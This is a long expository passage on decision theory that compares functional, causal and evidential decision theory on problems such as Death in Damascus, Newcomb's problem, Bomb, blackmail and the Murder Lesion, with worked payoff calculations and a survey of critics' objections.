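Schwarz begins with how mathematicians reason about impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that whatever follows from the supposition would be true if the supposition were, even when it is absurd. If the traveller reasons like this, he can conclude that if his algorithm returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, and also that Death would be in Damascus. Schwarz points out that in Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning implies that the second box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

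The next objection is that supposing a different output violates the laws of probability. When the traveller supposes that his algorithm returns "flee", he presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms entail that the algorithm returns "stay", so he is certain of the axioms and also certain that one of their consequences is false. The objection also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from more basic rules about preference and belief, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. According to Schwarz, that theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

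Schwarz's remaining worry is about what else would change if FDT gave a different output for one problem. We understand fairly well how to suppose that an event at a particular time and place had gone differently, but a fact about a function has no time or place, so it is unclear whether FDT would keep its actual outputs for all other problems. Suppose the traveller thinks that an algorithm that fled from Death would also flee from earthquakes, and that fleeing from earthquakes is worth $5 to him. Fleeing to Aleppo then looks worth $4, although going there tonight does nothing to protect him from earthquakes. Schwarz concludes that unless FDT holds the other outputs fixed, it will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

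Logicians have ways to stop an impossible supposition from implying everything. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) presents a recent one, starting with two conditionals about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. On the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both are true just because their first half is impossible.

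Huang and Wen add impossible worlds to the possible ones and sort them into two kinds. Some break a metaphysical law, for example by having water that isn't H₂O, but still obey classical logic. In the others, classical logic can fail, so a sentence and its negation may both be true. A selection function picks out the worlds relevant to a supposition, and the conditional is true if its second half holds in all of them.

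This answers Schwarz's first objection, since "if the algorithm returned 'flee', Death would be in Aleppo" can be true while "if the algorithm returned 'flee', Death would be in Damascus" is false. But it doesn't establish that the first is true and the second false, because the selection function is part of the model, and Huang and Wen's constraints on it don't settle where Death would be. Someone still has to decide that the relevant worlds are those in which Death's prediction matches the output, which is the same judgement they would make in drawing the arrow in FDT's graph.

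In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek answers the objection about probability by distinguishing the logical words an agent uses in its own thinking from those a theorist uses to describe the agent. When an agent supposes a contradiction, "A and not A" can have probability 1 in the agent's own language because the agent is using "and" or "not" in an unusual way. The same sentence still has probability 0 in the theorist's language, where the words have their classical sense. The laws of probability apply to the theorist's version, so the agent doesn't break them.

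Kocurek also suggests how an agent might learn which counterpossibles are true. It could look for other interpretations of its words under which the impossible sentence is true, and then check what else is true under them. He acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory, because there are many interpretations and which ones are reasonable depends on context. So he removes the incoherence but, like Huang and Wen, leaves open how the agent knows that Death would be in Aleppo.

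### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Schwarz doesn't see why FDT needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The traveller could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who flees in this situation", which is false but possible, since some agents do flee.

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, develops a similar idea. The phrase "the traveller's algorithm" can refer to the particular function the traveller has, or to whatever function he might have had. If a safe's combination is 7336, the combination could have been odd, even though the number 7336 couldn't have been. Similarly, the traveller could have had a function that returned "flee", even though the one he has couldn't have returned it. Death would then have read that function and gone to Aleppo, so fleeing is still worth −$1. Kocurek argues that the second reading gives FDT the verdicts its defenders want in Death in Damascus,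 Newcomb's problem and the smoking case.

In the substitution that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, the traveller imagines a new function while Death goes on predicting the old one, but in Kocurek's version the traveller has the different function before Death examines him.

The idea works less well when nobody has examined the agent. FDT is also meant to cover two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, or a distant twin who happens to run the same function. If the traveller had been a different kind of man, such a twin might well have been unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares want the two outputs to change together, which seems to require a supposition about the function itself. Schwarz's question about other problems also remains, because a man who fled from Death might differ from the traveller in many other ways.

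According to Kocurek, an agent has to make the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it runs and stays certain while supposing that the function's output is different. He thinks few people are ever in this position, since we know so little about how we decide. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be, and he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares had such agents in mind. The human traveller can therefore probably use FDT without counterpossibles, but the ideal agent they describe can't.

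### Does causal decision theory have the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to their critics that CDT faces a similar problem. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of physics allow the traveller only one act. When a causal agent considers the other act, it too imagines something that can't happen. They conclude that any principled objection to the idea that an agent controls its algorithm's output applies equally to the idea that the agent controls its physical act.

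Deliberating about an act makes sense even in a deterministic world, where the act is already settled. So the fact that the algorithm's output is already settled is not a good reason to call FDT deluded.

It doesn't answer Schwarz's objections, though, because the two agents imagine different kinds of impossibility. The laws of physics and the state of the world yesterday together imply that the traveller stays. We can still consistently describe a world in which he flees, if yesterday was slightly different or the laws have a small exception. Standard theories of counterfactuals cover such worlds, and probabilities remain coherent in them. But we can't consistently describe a world in which the function has a different output while its definition and the rules of arithmetic stay the same.

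CDT's graph is also difficult to construct. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently detailed description of the world contains no single thing called "the agent's action", only transistors or neurons. Someone has to group some of them into one node, which can leave out important effects, such as a machine overheating from too much computation. Both theories therefore depend on a good model, but only FDT requires a supposition that contradicts arithmetic.

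### When a predictor runs the same algorithm

Even with a good theory of impossible suppositions, the traveller would need to know what else changes with his output. In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill asked what makes it true that a predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent.

If an algorithm is a function from inputs to outputs, two programs run the same algorithm only if they give the same output for every input. Suppose Death's model of the traveller is perfect except that it wrongly predicts what he eats for breakfast. The model then computes a different function from the traveller, but it is still a good guide to where he will go. Kocurek mentions that for some purposes we may want a finer notion, on which two algorithms can differ even if they always give the same outputs. Exact matches would then be even rarer.

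How we label outputs also matters. Suppose one machine prints 1 for "stay" and 0 for "flee", and another does the reverse. Whether they agree depends on how we read the symbols. Death knows how to read his own notes, so this is no problem for him, but if nobody is reading the machines' outputs, there may be no right answer about whether they agree.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* holds that the output of a decent but imperfect model of an agent should vary with the agent's own output, but acknowledges that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has yet. A predictor's track record can't replace that theory, because a predictor who looked only at eye colour could be right about 99% of blue-eyed people without considering how any of them reasoned.

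Now suppose that Death relies on a rough sketch of the traveller. The traveller is sure that the sketch gives "stay" if he stays, and thinks there is a chance *t* that it would have given "flee" if his algorithm had returned "flee". As with the Death who might go to Damascus out of habit, staying is worth 0, while fleeing is worth −1 with probability *t* and 999 otherwise, an average of 999 − 1,000*t*. Because the fare is only $1, fleeing is better unless *t* is at least 0.999, so FDT recommends staying only if the traveller is almost certain that the sketch would have given "flee" too.

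### Psychopath Button

Two cases from the debate over CDT show how much FDT's advice depends on the graph. In the first, which the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would prefer a world without them, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives no figures for this case. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if you survive and −90 if you don't, that refraining is worth 0, and that 5% of people are psychopaths. If *c* is your probability of being one, CDT values pressing at

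10(1 − c) − 90c = 10 − 100c

When *c* is 5%, pressing is worth 5, so plain CDT recommends it, the advice Egan objected to. But if you then expect to press, you become more confident that you are a psychopath, and refraining looks better. Joyce's procedure ends with *c* at 10%. If only psychopaths press, you are then at least 90% sure that you will refrain.

In the paper's preferred graph for FDT, your algorithm determines both whether you press and whether you are a psychopath. The paper argues that to be a psychopath is to be disposed to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and that your algorithm fixes those dispositions. If your algorithm returned "press", you would be a psychopath and die, so you refrain. The paper accepts that people are born psychopaths or not and that no act can cause this to change.

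In another possible graph, mentioned in a note in the paper, psychopathy is a condition that sometimes bypasses a person's reasoning and directly controls what they do. Your algorithm's output then has no effect on whether you are a psychopath. If 5% of the people whose reasoning is in control have the condition, pressing is worth 5 and FDT recommends it. In both versions you could have the same evidence that only psychopaths press, but in the second that claim would stop being true if enough people followed FDT's advice.

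### Murder Lesion

Joyce's Murder Lesion has the same difficulty, which we can measure with the numbers given earlier. A hit is worth 10 and a miss is worth −30. Twenty percent of people have the lesion, and 80% of them shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* claims that agents using CDT shoot with a probability of 25%, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion. That seems to be a mistake. At equilibrium, 25% is the agent's probability of having the lesion, since −30 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 0. Her probability of shooting depends on how much each act reveals about the lesion. With the stated frequencies, people who shoot have a 2/3 chance of having it, and people who hold fire have a 1/19 chance. If she shoots with probability *s*, then

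(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 1/4

which gives s = 9/28, or about 32%. The two probabilities coincide only when the correlation is close to perfect. The paper calculates an average payoff of −7.5 for that case, whereas the stated frequencies give about −5.4. Either way, she does worse on average than someone who never shoots, so the correction doesn't remove the paper's objection to CDT.

To apply FDT, the paper divides people into two types. The first type automatically shoots with probability *y*, and the second type automatically holds fire with the same probability. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion belong to the first type with probability *x*, and people without it belong to the second type with probability *x*. FDT's output makes a difference only in the remaining 1 − *y* of cases, where shooting is worth 2 on average, as calculated earlier. Returning "shoot"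 is therefore worth 2 − 2*y*. This is positive unless *y* is 1, so FDT recommends shooting.

But the model can't then reproduce the frequencies in the story. If FDT recommends holding fire, the model gives 80% and 10% when *y* is 0.9 and *x* is 8/9. If FDT recommends shooting, matching those figures would require *y* to be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. With the values that fit the story, the model gives:

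| FDT's recommendation | People with the lesion who shoot | People without it who shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 80% | 10% |
| Shoot | 90% | 20% |

The story's figures therefore describe people who reach the opposite conclusion from FDT whenever they are free to reason. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the smoking case on behalf of EDT. They argue that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion, and the smoking case gives the agent false beliefs about people like itself. An FDT agent in Murder Lesion can reply that the other people don't follow FDT, but then it has less reason to treat itself as a random member of the population.

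Their treatment of the smoking case, in which the lesion changes what the agent wants, suggests another graph for Murder Lesion. Desires are among the inputs to FDT, so people with and without the lesion run FDT on different inputs, and the graph needs a separate node for each group's output. The agents can't tell which desires they have, so they don't know which node they are setting.

If the murder lesion works like this, the output for people with the lesion controls only shots that miss. Returning "shoot" for them is worth 0.2 × (−30) = −6, so FDT recommends that they not shoot. Returning "shoot" for everyone else is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so they shoot. This graph doesn't fit the story's shooting rates either, but it has the same payoffs and the same proportion of people with the lesion as the paper's graph, on which FDT recommends that everyone shoot.

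## Objections to letting unrealised cases decide the choice

Some critics reject logical decision theory because it tells agents to take account of cases that they know haven't happened. They think this is a mistake however accurately the agent reasons about such cases, so working out exactly what would be true if the traveller's algorithm returned "flee" would not answer their objection.

### Alternatives with a 0% chance

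In a one-sentence comment, a reader said the updateless answer to Death in Damascus "sounds wrong" because adding alternatives with a 0% chance can change it. The reader didn't specify these alternatives, which might be options the agent will never take or situations its evidence has already ruled out.

Options that an agent will never take usually make no difference to what FDT chooses. Suppose the traveller can also go to Homs for $50, and Death would foresee that too. FDT values going to Homs at −$50, so he still stays in Damascus. FDT values each output separately, so adding a bad one doesn't change the value of the others. Adding Homs does change the self-observing causal traveller's equilibrium, to about 35% each for Damascus and Aleppo and about 30% for Homs. Each destination then looks worth about $650 to him instead of about $500. With a hundred free destinations, each would look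 worth $990, although he would still die in whichever one he picked.

An unused option can matter under LDT if having it changes what someone else does. A perfectly safe hospital has this effect under Rule L, where Death has to spare anyone whom a warning wouldn't kill. The traveller never goes there, but his policy of hiding there if warned keeps him alive. This shouldn't seem strange, because chess players often move a piece to avoid a capture that then never happens, and causal decision theorists also take such captures into account.

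The comment is stronger if it is about situations the evidence has ruled out. Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in the comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you call it correctly, you can demand $2, and if you call it wrongly, you can pay her $1 or back out. She honours your demand only if she predicted you would pay after losing. You call heads, and the coin lands tails.

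| Policy after losing | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Back out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent that sees tails pays the dollar. If both sides of the coin had been tails, it would have refused, because paying would have cost $1 and gained nothing. In both versions the agent sees tails and assigns heads zero probability, yet giving the coin a heads side reverses its choice. If the probability of heads was *p* before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars, so the agent pays when *p* was above one third.

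Defenders reply that the predictor was responding to what the agent would do after tails. If a casino instead paid $2 on heads regardless of what the agent would do after tails, heads would add $1 to the average value of both policies. It would therefore not affect the choice, and the agent would keep its dollar. Arbital's formula for FDT sums over every outcome a policy might lead to, including those in which the agent observes something else, but these terms affect the choice only when they differ between policies. Cases that had zero probability from the start add nothing to the sum.

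A ruled-out situation therefore affects LDT's choice only when something in it depends on how the agent would respond to the actual one. This explains why paying was the better policy before the toss, but someone who has seen the coin land tails may reasonably ask why that should still matter.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case raises this question in a harsher form. You have to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nothing will ever predict your actions again.

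CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars, a policy of taking Left costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, compared with about $100 for taking Right. So FDT recommends Left unless *D* is more than about 10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death to save less than $100 when they drive across town, so the policy is easy to defend in advance. MacAskill objects to carrying it out when you can see the bomb.

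He thinks any decision theory should satisfy what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of each act's result should choose the act with the best result. The principle doesn't help a causal traveller in the standard Death in Damascus problem, because the traveller doesn't know where Death is until he has chosen. Someone who flees under Rule L is closer to the person in Bomb, because he pays for a journey he knows will end in his death.

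The answer to Bomb depends on what the simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left for free, so the bomb must be there by mistake. In that case, how you respond to a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and UDT also recommends Right, as another of MacAskill's readers pointed out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

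#### Replies to Bomb

Several readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs rules out too much. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is in town, she is safe whether or not she pays, so the principle requires her to keep her money. A hitchhiker who always follows the principle therefore dies in the desert, because the driver predicts that she won't pay.

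MacAskill answers by assessing acts and people separately. On his preferred view, not paying in town is the right act, but the right kind of person to be is someone who would pay. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating a decision theory as an account of which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. One reader complained that this settles the argument by definition. The distinction is coherent, but it means that the hitchhiker should become someone who will act wrongly when she gets to town.

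Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, defends taking Left. He says that UDT is optimal in the sense that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation. MacAskill replies with the example of choosing between two sandwiches. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility according to your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy, even according to the prior, is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer.

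Demski compares the person who takes Left and burns to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Her bad luck doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Vaniver says the same of people who board a plane that later crashes. These comparisons support the policy, but the gambler and the passengers have no choice left to make, whereas the person in Bomb can still take Right. A closer comparison would be a passenger with a parachute who sees that the plane is going down but stays in her seat because the airline charges $100 more to people who would jump.

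*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill grants this in his case, since the predictor ran a simulation, but he denies that this dependence gives the agent a reason to take a box with a bomb in it.

Another reply is that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before looking into the boxes. But the person in Bomb made no such commitment. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, two defenders of UDT considered someone who cares only about what happens to *her*, not to any simulated copy. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so nothing is at stake for her. If she is the real person, Left will kill her. They agreed that, without a prior commitment, it would be rational for her to take Right. UDT can't represent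 this kind of selfishness directly, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

### Blackmail for a dollar

In a less gruesome case from Schwarz, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers are less likely to target people who refuse, but Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

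One reader objected that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. As in the earlier blackmail case, whether it pays depends on how often she mistakenly targets people who would refuse. If she demands $1 and ruin would cost $1,000,000, FDT refuses as long as she targets fewer than one in a million of those people. An FDT agent whom she does target still accepts ruin rather than pay the dollar.

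Defenders also point out that few FDT agents will be this unlucky. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is to compare each theory's results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. On that test, someone who pays the blackmailer does better than someone who refuses. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, but the defenders can't prove theirs either, and it isn't obvious why an average over other people should give someone already facing the demand a reason to refuse.

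Schwarz thinks an agent can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. An agent who follows causal decision theory and has enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than submit, so blackmailers would leave him alone too. He would refuse because he preferred the result, without considering what FDT recommends. A reader replied that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. The objection seems fair if we are asking how to pursue a given set of goals, because Schwarz's solution changes those goals.

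Another of Schwarz's readers suggested a version with smaller sums. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would tell him to do on Friday, and would have paid him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. Under FDT, returning the $9 leaves Fred with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10, so he returns it. But he already has the $20, and Alice can't take any of it from him.

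### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a good chance he would never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children.

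To see when this happens, let a childless life be worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 60, and not existing 0. Let *t* be the probability that his father's choice depended on FDT's output in the way he suspects. Then

F(have children) = 60

F(don't) = 100(1 − t)

FDT recommends having children if *t* is above 0.4. Under CDT, he already exists whatever he does, so he compares 100 with 60 and has no children.

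Some readers objected that the story is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his existence must also have depended on his own father's choice, and so on forever. Schwarz answers that the agent needs only a reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice, which doesn't require an endless line of fathers.

Another reader called the comparison in Procreation unfair, because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Two-boxers make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has already given one-boxers better boxes to choose from. A defender who excuses FDT's result this way has to explain why the same excuse doesn't work for CDT in Newcomb's problem.

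The rarity of the bad result can't be used to defend FDT here, because every FDT agent who reasons this way has children and is miserable. The policy's supposed benefit is that these people exist at all. To count that as a benefit, someone who knows he exists has to treat a case in which he was never born as a loss to himself. This seems harder to accept than taking Left in Bomb, where nearly everyone with that policy lives and saves $100.

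### Fair problems

Both sides agree that a decision theory should help agents get what they want, but disagree about how to measure this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They accept that FDT agents would miss out if a mind reader paid $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT. But they consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They knew of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, though they had no formal definition of fairness.

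Joyce's answer to "why ain't you rich?" is that two-boxers had worse options. He illustrates it with Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a reply that Rachel envies only Irene's *choice*. The predictor doesn't care about Irene's genes or her reasoning, and Rachel could have made the same choice.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis agreed with the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He wanted to show that one-boxers also had to accept that a predictor can reward irrationality, so he imagined a predictor who announces that he will reward whichever choice EDT calls irrational. Such a predictor is impossible, because if the agent believed him, making that choice would be excellent news and EDT would call it rational. Lewis concluded that the argument about riches was a standoff, because each side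 could consistently keep its view of what the riches prove.

Similar reasoning protects FDT from a predictor who rewards a particular output in the problem at hand, since a large enough reward makes that output the one FDT recommends. It doesn't protect FDT from rewards for its behaviour in some other problem. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the predictions are perfect, the results are:

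| What you would do in the original problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because your payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the two cases are equally fair because in each the demon favours people with a certain disposition.

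An updateless agent that knew it might face either problem could take both into account. If it thought it would face the original with probability *p* and Newcomb's Revenge otherwise, a policy of taking one box in the original would be better when 999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p), or when *p* is above about 0.50025. If Newcomb's Revenge were more likely, it would take both boxes in both problems. So the case shows that one-boxing earns more only if enough predictors reward it, not that ranking policies is a mistake. One reader thought enough of them do, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz suspects that this argument depends on treating people as if they cared only about money, when real people also care about integrity and about each other.

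The word "depends" raises a further problem. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can use evidential dependence instead, and EDT will then often do better. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer makes the related complaint that the usual comparison is between people who had different opportunities. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't use fairness as a neutral standard without first defending their account of dependence.

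### A game that FDT always loses

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that makes their definition harder to state. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes any player who takes the same action as the copy. If Fiona and the copy run the same deterministic algorithm, Fiona always loses. Carl, a causal agent, might win because he can act differently from the copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to Fiona, even though its rules don't mention decision theories and everyone plays against the same copy of her. They would compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

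Death in Damascus becomes this kind of game if Death goes wherever an FDT traveller would go, whoever he is hunting. An FDT traveller stays in Damascus and dies, as usual. A causal traveller can work out that Death is in Damascus and ride safely to Aleppo for a payoff of 999. If Death instead modelled a particular causal traveller, an FDT traveller who could work out where the causal traveller would go could escape, but the causal traveller couldn't.

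| Whom Death models | FDT traveller | Causal traveller |
|---|---|---|
| An FDT traveller | Dies | Can escape |
| That causal traveller | Can escape | Dies |
| Whoever he is hunting | Dies | Dies |

The last row is the standard case. Death uses a prediction of each traveller's own choice, so followers of both theories have the same opportunity to survive. If a causal traveller does worse, it is because he paid the fare or made a bad side bet, not because Death singles out causal decision theorists.

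Demski offers a way to make this difference precise by representing a decision problem as a game tree with one player, in which the payoff depends only on chance and the player's moves. He says that this framework can't represent unfair problems. In the standard case, the tree is the same for everyone. The player moves once in Death's model and once in real life, and can't tell which is which. In the copy game, the trees differ because Fiona moves twice, while Carl moves once and treats the copy's move as a fixed fact. They are therefore playing different games, even though the rules are the same.

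A causal theorist needn't accept that this makes the standard case a fair test, because drawing the prediction as one of the traveller's own moves already treats it as something he controls. Schwarz argues that comparing people's wealth is relevant only if they face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters' better meals are no evidence for CDT. But Schwarz's argument doesn't explain away a loss in Death in Damascus, because every traveller there has the same options and Death treats them all alike.

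### Whether the traveller should have a stable preference

Many causal theorists, including Armendt, don't think the traveller's changing preferences need fixing. They hold that, whichever city he chooses, he would have lived if he had gone to the other one. Joyce holds that CDT gives correct answers even in outlandish cases where the agent is sure to regret whatever it does. On this view, a theory that gave the traveller a settled preference would fail to reflect how bad his situation is.

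Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this regret makes sense only if we suppose that a perfect predictor would have been wrong.

A causal theorist might defend the instability as the price of not "managing the news", Lewis's phrase for choosing an act because it would be good news rather than because it would do any good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, make this defence difficult. They write the value of an act under CDT as

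U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

*K* covers everything the act doesn't influence, and *C* covers everything downstream of the act. The first sum runs over the possibilities for *K* and the second over those for *C*. EDT replaces P(K) with P(K | A), so an act gets credit for being evidence of a good *K*. FDT uses the same formula as CDT but counts anything that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure as downstream.

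In their example of managing the news, captors toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner called John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, John sees a light that is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red.

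John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it earlier, and a rigged light gives him no evidence. The two lights may then be red and red, which makes torture 90% likely, or green and red, which makes it 50% likely, so his confidence should be between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, because paying is evidence that torture is less likely. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because paying can't change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view about how to reason after memory loss.

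*Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that causal theorists can't accuse FDT of managing the news. They can still object to its recommendations, its counterfactuals or its metaphysics. In Death in Damascus, CDT puts Death's location in *K*, and the probability of each location changes whenever the traveller changes his mind about what he will do. FDT puts the location in *C*, so the traveller's opinion about his own choice doesn't affect the calculation. Neither theory manages the news, but only CDT is unstable, so avoiding news management can't be what causes the instability. The causal theorist therefore has to defend putting Death's location in *K*.

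Isaacs and Levinstein also doubt that a rational act must be ratifiable, partly because that requirement sometimes rules out every option, as it does for the traveller. *Intentions and instability* defends CDT differently. It treats the agent's options as intentions and argues that this answers the objection Egan illustrates with his Psychopath Button case. Treating options as intentions is unlikely to make the traveller's preferences stable, though, because Death can predict intentions too. According to CDT, a traveller who intends to stay would still do better to intend to flee.

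Other causal theorists have focused on cases with a safe option. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells object that an unstable causal agent takes a risk when it should play safe, and Solomon replied in 2025 that this is true only if the agent is indifferent to risk. Suppose the traveller can pay $700 for a refuge that Death can't enter, which would leave him alive with a payoff of $300. An ordinary causal traveller refuses, because he values each city at $499.50 at equilibrium. The risk-averse traveller described earlier values each city at only about $249.50, so he takes the refuge. If the price were $800, the refuge would be worth only $200, and he too would refuse. An FDT traveller would take it at any price below $1,000.

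Solomon also suggests that causal theorists could reject risk aversion as irrational, and with it the intuition that the agent should play safe. They would then have to say that the traveller is right to turn down both refuges, even though he is certain that Death will be in whichever city he chooses instead.
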